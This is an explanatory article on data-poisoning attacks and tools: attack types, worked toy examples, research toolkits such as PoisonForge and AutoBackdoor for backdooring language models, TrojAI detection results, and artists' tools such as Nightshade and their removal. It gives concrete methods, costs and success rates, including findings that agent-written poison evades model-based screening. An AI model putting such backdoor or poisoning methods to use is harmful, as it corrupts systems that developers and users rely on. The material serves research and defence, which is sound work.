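# Data Poisoning Tools and the Debate over Publishing Them

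## What is data poisoning, and what skill does it take?

Data poisoning means deliberately corrupting the data that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns from, to change how the model behaves. The attacker does not have to break into anyone's computer. It can be enough to get false or misleading examples into the material a developer trains on, because the model then learns from them. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), dates the first known attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Software now does much of the poisoning work that once needed a machine-learning specialist, and some of it is free to download. People disagree about whether publishing such software does more good than harm. The answer depends partly on what makes poisoning hard and how much of that difficulty the software removes.

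### How models learn, and where outsiders can reach the data

A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a program runs examples through the model, measures its errors with a score called the loss, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. The model's rules come from the examples rather than from a programmer, so any pattern in the examples, true or false, can end up in the parameters.

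Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn in stages. In pretraining, the model practises predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection, mostly from the web. In fine-tuning, it trains on a much smaller set of example requests and good answers, and often on people's ratings of its replies. Many assistants also use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they fetch documents when a user asks a question and read them before answering.

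Web pages are the most open of these entry points, since anyone can post text that a crawler may later collect. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) says that poisoning any later stage takes access that ordinary web users lack. That is true of a company's private fine-tuning data, but NIST points out that some developers may collect fine-tuning examples and ratings from large numbers of people. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, also count over 100,000 public datasets on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. A fine-tuning set is smaller than a pretraining set, so each false example makes up more of it. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for attacks at this stage, assumes an attacker who can only add a few instruction-and-answer pairs to the set.

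Planting documents for a model to retrieve is a borderline case of data poisoning. It leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so the effect should vanish once someone removes the documents. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites one such attack, PoisonedRAG, that succeeded more than 90% of the time with five planted documents per target question. Memory poisoning, which some marketers use, plants false facts or instructions in what an assistant stores about a user. It also leaves the parameters unchanged, so its effect should vanish once someone removes the planted entries.

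### Three kinds of poisoning

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, sorts attacks by what the attacker wants and illustrates them with a system that reads street signs.

- **Availability poisoning** lowers the model's overall quality. The system starts misreading stop signs in general as speed limits.
- **Targeted poisoning** changes the output for particular inputs and leaves the rest alone. The system misreads one chosen stop sign.
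- **A backdoor** is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a small sticker. The system misreads any stop sign that carries the sticker.

Developers tend to notice availability attacks because the model's accuracy falls. A model poisoned by either of the other two kinds of attack can pass ordinary tests. Researchers measure these attacks by the attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the attacker gets the intended behaviour. They usually report it with the poisoning rate, the share of the training data that is poisoned.

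The categories are less distinct for language models. *PoisonForge* studies attacks in which the model inserts the attacker's content whenever a user asks for a certain kind of task. These attacks have no trigger to find, and the poisoned examples look like ordinary ones.

The crudest poison is a mislabelled example, such as a picture of a stop sign labelled "speed limit", which a human checker can catch. In clean-label poisoning, the labels look correct and the attacker alters the example itself, often with a perturbation, a change meant to be too small for people to notice.

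### The attacker's problem as a formula

Cinà and colleagues write the attacker's task as one optimisation nested inside another. For an availability attack it is:

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; L(\mathcal{V}, \mathcal{M}, \theta^{\star}) \quad \text{such that} \quad \theta^{\star} \in \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D} \cup \mathcal{D}_p^{\delta}, \mathcal{M}, \theta)$$

The right-hand side represents the developer's training run. The symbol $\cup$ means that the clean data, $\mathcal{D}$, and the attacker's examples, $\mathcal{D}_p^{\delta}$, are pooled. $\mathcal{M}$ is the model, $\theta$ is its parameters, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss. "Arg min" means the parameters that make this loss smallest, and $\theta^{\star}$ is the finished model's parameters.

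The left-hand side is the attacker's choice. $\delta$ represents the attacker's changes to the poison, and $\Delta$ is the set of allowed changes, such as those too small to see. $\mathcal{V}$ is a separate set of clean examples, and $L$ measures the finished model's errors on it. The attacker chooses the poison so that the model trained on clean data plus poison does as badly as possible. For a targeted attack or a backdoor, the attacker instead looks for poison that keeps errors on $\mathcal{V}$ low while making the chosen inputs, or the inputs carrying the trigger, produce the outputs the attacker wants.

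Optimizing poisoned data is difficult because the problem is nested. To judge how good a batch of poison is, the attacker has to know what model the developer would get by training on it.

Poisoning a toy classifier takes only arithmetic. Suppose the classifier assigns a number to class A or class B, whichever has the nearer average. Ten training points in A average 0 and ten in B average 10, so the boundary is at 5 and an input of 7 counts as B. An attacker then adds five false points, all at 20 and all labelled A. The fifteen A points now add up to 100 and average 6.67, which moves the boundary to (6.67 + 10) / 2 = 8.33, so the input of 7 now counts as A. Honest inputs close to 0 or 10 are still classified correctly, so a developer who tests only typical examples won't notice the change.

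Training here means computing two averages, so the attacker can work out by hand how few false points the attack needs. If no false point can be above 20, the attacker needs three to move the boundary past the input of 7, to 7.31. Two would move it only to 6.67.

Small changes to the example produce the other kinds of attack. For availability poisoning, the attacker places the five false points at 40, which moves A's average to 13.33, beyond B's. Honest A points near 0 are then closer to B's average, so the classifier gets the whole class wrong. For a backdoor, the example needs a second measurement that is 0 in all honest data. The attacker adds five false points labelled A, each with a first measurement of 10 and a second of 20. The classifier still sorts honest inputs correctly, but it labels a typical B input as A if someone sets its second measurement to 20.

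In the toy example, clean-label poisoning takes more points than poisoning with false labels. If a checker removes every point labelled A that lies above 5, five poisoned points at 5 shift the boundary only to 5.83, and the attacker needs more than forty to get the input 7 classified as A. NIST reports that real clean-label backdoors also typically need more poisoned examples than attacks with false labels.

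### Four parts of the difficulty

A real attacker has to design the poison, compute it, get it into the right training data and check that it worked. These tasks require different resources, and skill in one helps little with the others.

**Designing the poison.** Designing a false example could take serious mathematics in 2017, as Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues show in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017). They wanted to improve the example step by step, which requires calculating how the trained model's errors would change if the example were slightly different. Part of that change is indirect, because a different example would have led training to different parameters. Earlier attacks calculated this part with an equation that holds only when training has reached an exact optimum. They also had to invert a matrix, a table with one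 row and one column per parameter. The memory this takes grows with the square of the number of parameters, and the computing time grows with the cube. For the largest network in the paper, with more than 450,000 parameters, the matrix would have had some 200 billion entries.

They got round this by running the training for a limited number of steps and then running it backwards, recomputing each earlier state of the model and adding up the false example's influence at each step. The computation required then grows only with the number of steps. Anyone building such an attack from scratch needed to understand nested optimisation and automatic differentiation well, and to know the victim's training procedure well enough to reverse it. In the main experiments, the attacker also knew everything about the target, including its training data.

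Even so, the results were mixed. With control of 15% of the training data, the attack pushed the error of two simple spam filters up to 30%, and that of a very small neural network up to 25%. Adding ten poisoned images to 1,000 training images did not significantly change the error of the 450,000-parameter network, which read handwritten digits. The same number of poisoned images roughly doubled the error of a simpler classifier, from 2% to 4.3%. The researchers called the deep-network test a proof of concept, so it is weak evidence that deep networks are safe, but it does show how little all that expertise achieved at the time.

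Other attacks were easy to design from the start. BadNets, also from 2017, put a small patch on some training images and changed their labels. Cinà and colleagues note that fixed triggers like this need no optimisation, though they may work less well and be easier to spot. With language models, designing an attack can be as simple as writing text. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues hand-wrote short texts favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and mixed small amounts of them into pretraining data. The resulting models leaned towards that company.

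Optimising poison can require training a model repeatedly, or at least simulating its training. In his doctoral thesis, *Vulnerability of Machine Learning*, Cinà calls an attack scalable if its running time stays manageable as targets become more complex, and many early attacks are not scalable in this sense. Fixed triggers and handwritten text need almost no computing, so an attacker with little machine time can use them instead, but they are less stealthy or less effective.

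**Data access** is the ability to get chosen content into the data that a particular model will learn from. For years researchers mostly assumed that attackers had it, and a survey, *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), still includes that assumption in its definition of poisoning. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Some large image datasets are lists of web addresses, and some of the listed domains had expired, so anyone who bought one could choose what later downloaders received from it. The team calculated that they could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a widely used set of captioned images, for $60. They warned the maintainers of all ten datasets they studied, and six have since made this route harder by adding integrity checks, which let downloaders detect changed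 content.

Graf and colleagues measured a more general route, posting comments on other people's web pages. To avoid harming real sites, they simulated the comments on pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that developers use to clean training data. Together, these rates mean that an attempt would succeed on about 0.13% of pages. About 250 poisoned documents can be enough for a backdoor, and to get that many into the training data an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. Automated posting makes that feasible, but the attacker cannot choose which pages get in. Advertisements did not work, because their text never reaches the crawler's plain-text output.

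**Checking that it worked.** Papers on poisoning tend to make it look easier than it is to check whether an attack worked. Fendley and colleagues observe that many of them assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure, so the researchers can run it themselves and see whether the poison works. An outsider usually has to test the poison on a stand-in model, and the results may not carry over to the real one. When Muñoz-González and colleagues tried poison made for a simple classifier on their deep network, it had no effect. The attacker in the toy example faces the same risk. If class A has a hundred honest points where the attacker expected ten, the five false points at 20 move the boundary only from 5 to 5.48.

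Later training can also weaken the poison. After fine-tuning on clean data, the smallest model that Graf and colleagues tested kept about 40% of the poison's effect, and a model with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%. An attacker can query the finished model once it is public, but by then the poison may have been online for months without the attacker having a chance to adjust it.

NIST calls poisoning attacks "difficult to mount in the real world", since they require some control over training. The real cases it lists involve systems that kept learning from what the public sent them. Twitter users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, in less than a day in 2016, and spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's filter. Access was free in both cases, and the attackers could watch the results and try again. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a study for Israel's Institute for National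 Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) describes attacks on language models already in use as still largely theoretical. He also argues that the barrier to entry is often lower than for conventional cyber operations, because attackers may only need to leave corrupted material where future systems are likely to collect it. This is a fair point about attempting an attack, but Graf's figures suggest that succeeding against a chosen model is harder.

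### Dual-use and uplift

In the wider debate on risky research, a tool is called dual-use if it can be used for attack as well as for defence or research. The 2017 algorithm is a clear example. It was designed to measure how badly poisoning could hurt a system in the worst case, and any algorithm that does this can also be used to attack.

Uplift is how much a tool raises a person's chance of success. Since an attack needs all four parts to go right, uplift depends on which parts the person would struggle with on their own. In a hypothetical case where the parts are independent, someone has a 10% chance of designing working poison, a 1% chance of getting it into the right data, and is certain to succeed at the other two parts. Their overall chance is 0.1%. A tool that raises their chance of designing working poison to 90% makes the overall chance nine times as high, but that is still only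 0.9%.

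## What do research toolkits do for their users?

Research toolkits handle most of the design of poisoned data and some of the computation needed to produce it. They offer almost no help with data access, and users can check an attack only on models they already control. Researchers wrote most of these toolkits to test defences and published them as ordinary open-source software.

### How a published attack becomes a function

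A paper on poisoning describes a method and reports experiments on a few datasets. Anyone who wants to try the attack on other data has to adapt the researchers' code or write their own. A toolkit spares them this work by providing the attack as a function that they can run on their own data. The manual page for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.attacks.poisoning* module lists at least eleven poisoning attacks with a common interface, so someone who has learned to run one can run the others with little extra study.

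One of these attacks is feature collision, a clean-label attack on image classifiers that Shafahi, Huang and colleagues published in 2018. The attacker wants a model to misread one particular image, the target, and starts from an ordinary picture of something else, the base. Before a neural network chooses a label, it turns the image into a list of numbers called features. The attack searches for a picture $p$ that looks like the base $b$ but has nearly the same features as the target $t$:

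$$\min_{p} \; \lVert f(p) - f(t) \rVert^2 + \beta \, \lVert p - b \rVert^2$$

Here $f$ computes the features, and $\beta$ sets how much weight is given to keeping the picture similar to the base. The program alternates between moving the picture's features closer to the target's and pulling the picture itself back towards the base. A human checker sees a base picture with the correct label, but a model that trains on it tends to give the same label to anything with similar features, including the target.

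The user supplies a trained classifier, the target, some base pictures and the name of the network layer that contains the features. The library works out how to change each pixel, repeats this many times and returns the altered pictures. Nearly all the numerical settings have default values, so the user doesn't have to derive or even understand the formula. They still have to write some Python and find a classifier whose features resemble the victim's.

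The toolkit saves much less work for a simple backdoor, because a competent programmer could write the function for it in an afternoon. The backdoor function documented on SecML-Torch's *secmlt.adv.poisoning package* page takes a dataset, code that adds the trigger, the label the attacker wants and the share of examples to alter, and it returns a dataset with the trigger and the new labels in place.

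All these functions work on data that is already on the user's computer, and the poison has no effect until someone trains a model on it. By contrast, Nightshade, a poisoning program for artists, alters pictures that its users were going to post online anyway.

The functions also depend on what the user knows about the victim. The toolbox's attack on support vector machines, an older type of classifier, requires the training data ($\mathcal{D}$ in the attacker's formula) and separate validation data ($\mathcal{V}$). A researcher has both, but an outsider has to find substitutes.

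### From classifiers to language models

IBM launched the toolbox in April 2018, at first mainly to deal with attacks on finished models. Its first major poisoning feature was a defence, which IBM Research announced later that year in a post titled *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.3.0*. This detector groups training examples by the activity they cause inside the network and uses the groups to pick out manipulated ones. IBM said the library differed from similar projects mainly in its focus on defence.

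Another early library, *secml* (Melis, Demontis and colleagues, 2019), started with attacks, and its developers planned to add new defences later. The software, from the University of Cagliari and the company Pluribus One, could poison support vector machines and many other classifiers. One of the developers, Battista Biggio, had also worked on the 2017 back-gradient attack. The team worked out the gradients that poisoning requires and added them to classifiers from scikit-learn, a standard Python package, so users needed less expertise to run such attacks. The team reported more than 700 users soon after releasing the code publicly in August 2019.

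Attacks on classifiers aim for a wrong label, but attacks on language models have to produce text, so they required new tools. *BackdoorLLM* (2024), from a team led by Yige Li, offers a standard procedure for running and assessing several kinds of backdoor attack, along with defences to test them against. Some of the attacks poison fine-tuning data. Others edit the model's parameters or interfere with its internal activity while it runs. These aren't data poisoning, because they require access to the model itself.

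*PoisonForge*, which researchers at Northeastern University and the company DatologyAI released in May 2026, also automates writing the poisoned examples. The user chooses what sort of content the poisoned model should insert into its answers, such as a year or a place name, and a few other properties of the examples. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, drafts them. A second model scores how naturally the inserted content fits, and the program keeps the best of up to three drafts.

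The team fine-tuned 12 open models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 clean examples and 10 poisoned ones. On the main task, writing a poem from a title, the attack success rate averaged 38.8% across 16 versions of the poison. With the best version for each model, it was above 70% for 11 of the 12. The average better indicates what an attacker would get if they couldn't try many versions on the victim's model. On two story-writing tasks, the averages were 22.0% and 12.3%.

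The victim's training method made a larger difference. The results above come from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources by training only a small add-on to the model. The attack succeeded 43.1% of the time with LoRA, but only 4.7% with full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the model's parameters. The team suggests that the poison's influence is diluted when training can change every parameter. But they also made each adjustment about ten times smaller in full fine-tuning, which could explain part of the gap.

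*PoisonForge* also begins to address the problem of checking, with a small program trained to predict from the properties of the poison and the task whether an attack's success rate would be high, medium or low. When the team held out each of the two story-writing tasks in turn, the program was right 83% and 75% of the time. An attacker could use such forecasts to skip some trial runs, which each take about half an hour on a powerful graphics processor (GPU). But the forecasts depend on the victim training roughly as the researchers did, and the LoRA comparison shows how badly they could fail otherwise.

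### Why benchmarks need working attacks

To test a detector, researchers have to run it on models they know are poisoned and models they know are clean. Poisoned models from real attacks are too rare and too poorly documented for this, so someone has to poison models for the test. If the attacks are weak or all alike, a high score is little evidence that the detector works.

The largest effort of this kind was TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, that started in 2020. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes how the testers trained 19,264 models and put backdoors in about half of them. They released some to the public and kept others secret. Research teams submitted their detectors as sealed software packages, which NIST ran on the secret models, so nobody could tune a detector to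 the answers.

The first models read traffic signs. The testers pasted coloured shapes onto pictures of signs and changed the labels. They also put shapes on other signs but left those labels correct, so that the model would learn a specific rule instead of reacting to any coloured shape. Later triggers worked only in one position or colour, or were filters over the whole picture. In models that locate objects, a trigger could make one animal in a herd disappear from the output.

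The testers' first attempts to poison language models were too easy to detect. They had trained the models to answer a fixed phrase with a fixed response, and a model given the first word of the phrase would often complete it. For a later round, they had another language model write poisoned responses that answered the user's question correctly and then shifted into an advertisement for a made-up product. Models trained on these responses invented new advertisements to suit new questions.

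The teams settled on two approaches to detection. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast but works less well on large models. Trigger inversion reconstructs the trigger from the model's behaviour, which takes much more computing. Reese and colleagues score detectors by the chance that they rate a poisoned model as more suspicious than a clean one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. In 15 of the 17 rounds they list for trigger inversion, the best team scored above 0.9. Four teams had perfect scores in the first language-model round.

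That round's test set had only 12 models, and the testers included a poisoned model only if every trigger in it worked more than 95% of the time. Reese and colleagues then tried those four teams' best detectors on 12 models whose backdoors worked less often. The results varied widely, and in the worst case the score fell to about chance. An attacker who accepts an unreliable backdoor might therefore escape detectors that look perfect on a benchmark. But in an earlier question-answering round, the typical detector's score fell by less than 0.05 when the testers switched to weaker backdoors.

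Some clean models had learned false shortcuts on their own, such as linking cows with grass, and detectors mistook these for backdoors. The final report concludes that detectors built for one type of AI often fail on another, that nobody can yet remove a backdoor with certainty, and that large language models are a "security crisis". The largest models in the programme had 9 billion parameters, so it offers little evidence about the largest commercial systems.

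TrojAI's purpose was defence, but it also produced software for making poisoned data. The public package described in TrojAI's *Getting Started* guide generates datasets with triggers, then trains and evaluates models on them. Other benchmarks publish the poisoned data itself. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, who run one at the University of Maryland, require entrants to put their poisoned datasets online so that others can check the results without having to recreate the data. Anyone who wants to study a successful attack can download the same files.

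### A toolkit without defences

Most of these projects include defences or plan to add them, but TOAN, short for "Text. Object. And. Noise.", has none. According to the developer's page on the Python package index, PyPI's *TOAN*, the tool is meant to make poisoned datasets easier to produce for research and education. It has ten methods for images, several for text, and two for captioned images. Users type short commands instead of writing programs, and the software downloads standard research datasets for them.

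In *The Poison in the Pipeline* (December 2025), an announcement republished by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, the developer writes, "I deliberately excluded detection and defense tools from TOAN". The developer explains that TOAN is for red teams, who attack a system to test it. The developer had wanted tools for both attack and defence, started with attack, and had found no ready-made source of poisoned data that combined images and text.

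TOAN adds convenience more than new capability. Its image methods include feature collision and gradient matching, which IBM's toolbox also has, and one of its text methods just replaces one phrase with another, which any text editor can do. Leaving out the defences doesn't make the poison stronger, but it makes the kit less useful to a developer or careful attacker who wants to know whether a filter would catch the poison. Either could run detectors from another library on TOAN's output, but they would need some of the programming skill that TOAN otherwise spares them.

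Some toolkits show many more signs of maintenance than others. The evidence for the older libraries is mostly indirect, since a manual can stay online long after work on the code has stopped.

| Toolkit | Makers | What it attacks | Defences | Signs of upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | IBM | Mainly classifiers, some image generators | Yes, since 2018 | Manual online in May 2026 |
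| secml | University of Cagliari, Pluribus One | Support vector machines and other classifiers | New ones planned in 2019 | A newer library, SecML-Torch, carries the name |
| *BackdoorLLM* | Team led by Yige Li | Language models | Yes | Additions planned in November 2025 |
| *PoisonForge* | Northeastern University, DatologyAI | Language models | None tested | New in May 2026, code in an anonymous repository |
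| TOAN | One developer | Models for images, text, or both | None, by choice | A single release, version 0.1.0 |

### Handing the work to AI agents

The additions planned for *BackdoorLLM* come from *AutoBackdoor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), which presents its method as a way to test defences. The method gives most of the attacker's work to an AI agent, a language model that carries out a task in several steps and checks its own output. A person specifies the topic, the style of trigger and the behaviour they want. The agent proposes a trigger, writes the poisoned examples, and reviews each one to keep, revise or discard it. It then starts the fine-tuning.

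The researchers tried this on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The first test aimed to make the model recommend a particular restaurant chain when the trigger appeared. With 200 poisoned examples added to 1,000 clean ones, the attack succeeded between 94% and 97% of the time. In a second test, which planted a false statement about a company, the success rate was 98% for Llama and 100% for Mistral but only 63% for Qwen. A third test aimed to make a larger Qwen model write favourable peer reviews of scientific papers. The highest success rate was 56%, when half the training data was poisoned.

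Attacks designed by hand did about as well as the agent's on the first two tests. On Qwen, one of the simplest planted the false statement 90% of the time. But the agent's attacks were harder to detect. When the researchers had GPT-4 look for suspicious prompts in the restaurant test, it caught nearly all of those from the simplest handmade attacks, 40% to 70% of those from subtler ones, and only 5% to 8% of those from the agent's. This result matters to developers who rely on a language model to screen training data.

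Li and colleagues also say that the agent's backdoors are harder to remove, but their figures support this only weakly. They tried four defences on the Llama model: more fine-tuning, pruning (deleting parts of the network), and two specialised methods called CleanGen and CROW. Averaged over the four defences and the first two tests, the agent's backdoors still worked about 80% of the time, compared with about 76% for the handmade ones. More fine-tuning worked better against the agent's false statement than against any of the handmade versions. More worryingly, none of the four defences worked well against any of the backdoors.

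The whole process took about 21 minutes for an attack with 100 poisoned examples and cost roughly 30 cents in computing, plus two cents in fees for GPT-4o-mini, the small OpenAI model used for the writing. With costs this low, designing and computing poison for a small fine-tuning set is no longer much of an obstacle.

The researchers controlled the training set in every experiment, and the agent did nothing to get the poison into anyone else's data. They also attacked GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service and reached a success rate of 99.85%, but they uploaded the poisoned file by hand, and it changed only their own customised version of the model. A real attacker would have to persuade another customer to train on the file or to use the poisoned version.

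If a small model from 2024 can write effective poison, the stronger coding agents of 2026 may make toolkits less important. An agent that can read a paper and write working code could rebuild many of the functions in these libraries, or repair an abandoned library. There may be little to rebuild for attacks on language models, since the poison is often just text.

The evidence for this is indirect. In *AutoBackdoor*, the researchers designed the procedure, wrote the agent's instructions and set the rules for accepting an example, which left the agent a narrow job. GPT-4o's job in *PoisonForge* was similarly narrow. Neither project shows what a beginner could do with help from a general coding agent. A direct test would give beginners the same poisoning task on an isolated model, some with a toolkit, some with a coding agent and some with neither, and compare how many succeed. It would also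 measure how often commercial agents refuse.

Researchers will still have a use for shared libraries even if agents turn out to help attackers more. Two detectors can be compared fairly only if they are tested against the same attack, and separate implementations of the same paper tend to differ in small ways. According to the manual for IBM's toolbox, its version of feature collision differs from the original in one detail, and users should change a setting to compensate.

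## How do the tools made for artists, website owners and marketers work?

A person can use Nightshade, Poison Fountain or CiteMET without knowing any machine learning and without finding a way to get poison into someone else's data. Artists already post pictures that crawlers collect, website owners have pages that crawlers visit, and marketers have readers who click on links. The tools supply all or most of the poison. How well they work is much less certain, because researchers have measured Nightshade's effect only on models they trained or updated themselves, and there are no comparable figures for the other two.

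### How Nightshade attaches a word to the wrong picture

Nightshade is a free program for Windows and Mac from the University of Chicago. An artist gives it a picture, and it returns one that looks almost the same but should teach an image generator something false. Image generators draw pictures from written requests, called prompts, and learn to do so from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, mostly from the web. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) built Nightshade to give artists a way to deter companies from using their work without permission. Companies can ignore opt-out lists and the instructions that websites leave for crawlers, and artists can't reliably tell whether they have.

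Corrupting one word in such a large model doesn't take the millions of pictures that many people had assumed, based on attacks on classifiers that often needed 5% to 20% of the training data. The Chicago team realised that the attacker only has to compete with the clean pictures connected to that word, which can be a tiny share of the total. They call this concept sparsity. In LAION-Aesthetic, a public collection of 600 million captioned pictures, "dragon" appears in 0.049% of captions and "fantasy" in 0.04%.

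In their first, crude attack, they tried to corrupt the word "dog" by putting captions about dogs on pictures of cats. With 1,000 such pairs in the training data, the models drew the wrong thing more than 90% of the time. But software that compares captions with pictures could find 89% of the mismatched pairs, so the team looked for a way to make the pictures match their captions.

The method they settled on is closely related to feature collision, the clean-label attack that IBM's toolbox offers. The program starts with an ordinary photo of a dog and a caption that is plainly about dogs. It gets a typical picture of a cat, called the anchor, from an existing image generator. It then alters the dog photo until its features are close to the cat's:

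$$\min_{\delta} \; \lVert F(x+\delta) - F(a) \rVert^2 + \alpha \, \max(\lVert \delta \rVert_{\text{LPIPS}} - p,\; 0)$$

Here $x$ is the dog photo, $\delta$ is the perturbation, $a$ is the anchor and $F$ computes the features. LPIPS is a standard estimate of how different two pictures look to a person. The second term is zero while the visible change stays below a limit, $p$, and grows above it at a rate set by $\alpha$. So the program can move the features any distance towards the cat, provided the photo still looks like the same dog.

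The altered photo can do harm because most image generators of the time learned from features rather than from pixels. In training, a program mixes random noise into a picture's features, and the model learns to restore them with the caption as a guide. Ordinary dog photos train the model to link the word "dog" with dog features, but poisoned ones train it to link the word with cat features, even though people can't see a cat in them. When someone later asks for a dog, the model produces cat features, and its decoder, which turns features back into pixels, draws a cat.

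The researchers attribute the strength of Nightshade's poison to its consistency. Ordinary dog photos vary a lot in pose, background and caption, so the adjustments they make to the model partly cancel out. Nightshade's anchors are all typical cats and its captions are all clearly about dogs, so the adjustments add up. When the researchers tried the same kind of attack with the perturbations from Glaze, an earlier tool for artists, they needed about 800 pictures to succeed, compared with about 100 for Nightshade.

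### What the Nightshade experiments found

Shan and colleagues attacked four models. They trained one from scratch on a million captioned pictures and updated three existing open models, Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd, with 100,000 new pictures plus the poisoned ones. With 50 poisoned pictures, the models drew the wrong thing 70% to 80% of the time, and with 200 they did so more than 84% of the time. Even when a poisoned model drew the right thing, the picture often had obvious errors, such as a dog with six legs.

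Artists can't know which model a company is training, so poison made with one model needs to work on others. In the team's tests with 200 poisoned pictures, it did so between 72% and 90% of the time. The damage also spread to related words. When the team attacked a single word with 100 pictures, the attack succeeded 85% of the time for the word itself, 76% for its closest neighbours and only 5% for distant words. A company therefore couldn't solve the problem by changing "dog" to "puppy" in its users' prompts. Poisoning "fantasy art" also spoiled pictures in the style of Michael Whelan, a well-known fantasy painter, although the prompt mentioned only his name.

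Many attacks at once damaged the model's output overall. When the team poisoned 250 words with 100 pictures each, Stable Diffusion XL scored worse on standard quality measures than an image generator from 2017. The paper calls this a moderate number of attacks, but it comes to 25,000 poisoned pictures against 100,000 clean ones, a far higher rate than artists are likely to achieve.

The headline figure of 100 pictures also depends on the size of the experiment. About one caption in a thousand in LAION-Aesthetic contains the word "dog", so an update with 100,000 of its pictures would include roughly 100 of dogs, as many as the poisoned ones. For the model trained from scratch, the number of poisoned pictures needed was about 2% of the clean pictures related to the word, and rose in proportion to them. That model had seen an average of only 2,260 related pictures per word. All of LAION-Aesthetic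 has about 624,000 pictures related to dragons, so if the 2% figure holds at that scale, an attack on "dragon" would need some 12,500 poisoned pictures, and one on "portrait" nearly 400,000. These would all have to end up in the training data, and the artists would have to target the same word. Shan and colleagues suggest that film studios and other owners could coordinate their choices, but individual artists would find this hard.

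The poison held up well against the defences the team tried. They gave the defender access to the method and added 300 poisoned pictures for each word.

| Defence | Share of poison caught | Fall in attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Discard pictures that cause unusually large errors in training | 47% | Under 5% |
| Discard pictures that seem not to match their captions | 47% | Under 4% |
| Replace all captions with automatic ones | Does not look for poison | Under 6% |
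| Look for pictures with an unusual effect on the parameters | Under 32% | Not reported |

Catching 47% of 300 poisoned pictures leaves 159, still more than the attack needs. Automatic captioning failed as a defense because the software labeled a poisoned photo of a dog "dog", as a person would. Later training on clean data didn't help much either. A model trained on 500 poisoned pictures still failed 84% of the time after an update with 200,000 clean ones.

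### Glaze, and software that removes the protection

Glaze protects an artist's style. Someone who wants to imitate a painter can download an open image generator and fine-tune it on 10 to 20 of the painter's works. Glaze alters the features of those works so that the model can't learn the style properly. Glaze depends on the artist having protected most of the pictures the imitator collects, and it affects only the imitator's copy of the model. Nightshade is meant to damage the original model for all its users. The University of Cambridge reported in 2025 that people had downloaded the two programs almost nine million times in total.

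Anyone who trains image generators can also download these protection tools. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) used them to build software that removes the protection. Running clean pictures through a tool such as Nightshade gives pairs of images, one with the perturbation and one without. A neural network trained on such pairs learns to extract the perturbation from a picture. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), LightShed then measures how much information the network's output contains. If there is enough to suggest that the picture is protected, the software subtracts the perturbation.

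LightShed recognised 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and raised no false alarms on clean ones. By contrast, the filters in the Chicago team's tests wrongly flagged about 10% of clean data, which would make a company with a billion pictures discard about 100 million good ones. LightShed also worked on Glaze, and a single version could recognise the perturbations of different tools.

A new version of Nightshade with a different kind of perturbation might get past LightShed at first. But its makers would have to give it to artists, and anyone with a copy could produce new pairs and retrain the detector. Pictures that artists had already posted would still carry the old perturbation. The LightShed team gives its code only to researchers who ask for it, so a company might have to rebuild the software from the paper. That shouldn't be hard for a firm that trains its own image generators.

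Some methods of removing protection need no examples of protected pictures. Noisy Upscaling adds random noise to a picture and has a model redraw it in higher resolution. It led to a dispute between Glaze's makers and Nicholas Carlini over how researchers should release such attacks. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) removes protection with ordinary models such as FLUX, which many people already use to edit pictures. With these models, removing the protection takes little more expertise than adding it.

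Shan and colleagues argue that Nightshade would be useful even if companies learned to detect it, because they would then leave the protected pictures out of their training data, as the artists wanted. This was reasonable in 2023, when a company's best option was to discard the pictures. Companies can now clean the pictures and train on them, so the argument holds only for companies that don't bother to clean them.

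There is no public sign that Nightshade has harmed a commercial image generator, but this is weak evidence that it hasn't, since a company would have little reason to announce the damage. The newest model in the original experiments dates from 2023, and later research has concentrated on removing the perturbation rather than on testing whether it still harms newer models. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides some anecdotes, drawn from 931,640 posts in 25 Reddit communities that discuss AI. In communities that favour or debate AI, 14 posts reported a removal tool, removal code or a training test in which the protection failed. One person claimed that new image models learn from protected pictures without difficulty. People who post such reports usually want the tools to fail, and they rarely describe their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them.

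### How Poison Fountain works

Poison Fountain, which started in January 2026, supplies faulty computer code for crawlers to collect. It targets language models, which learn to program partly from code on the web. Its organisers say they agree with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that machine intelligence threatens humanity. In a statement quoted by Futurism, they say they "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". They don't give their names, but Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, says there are five of them and that some work for major American AI companies. Both outlets took this from The Register, a technology news site, and neither confirms it independently.

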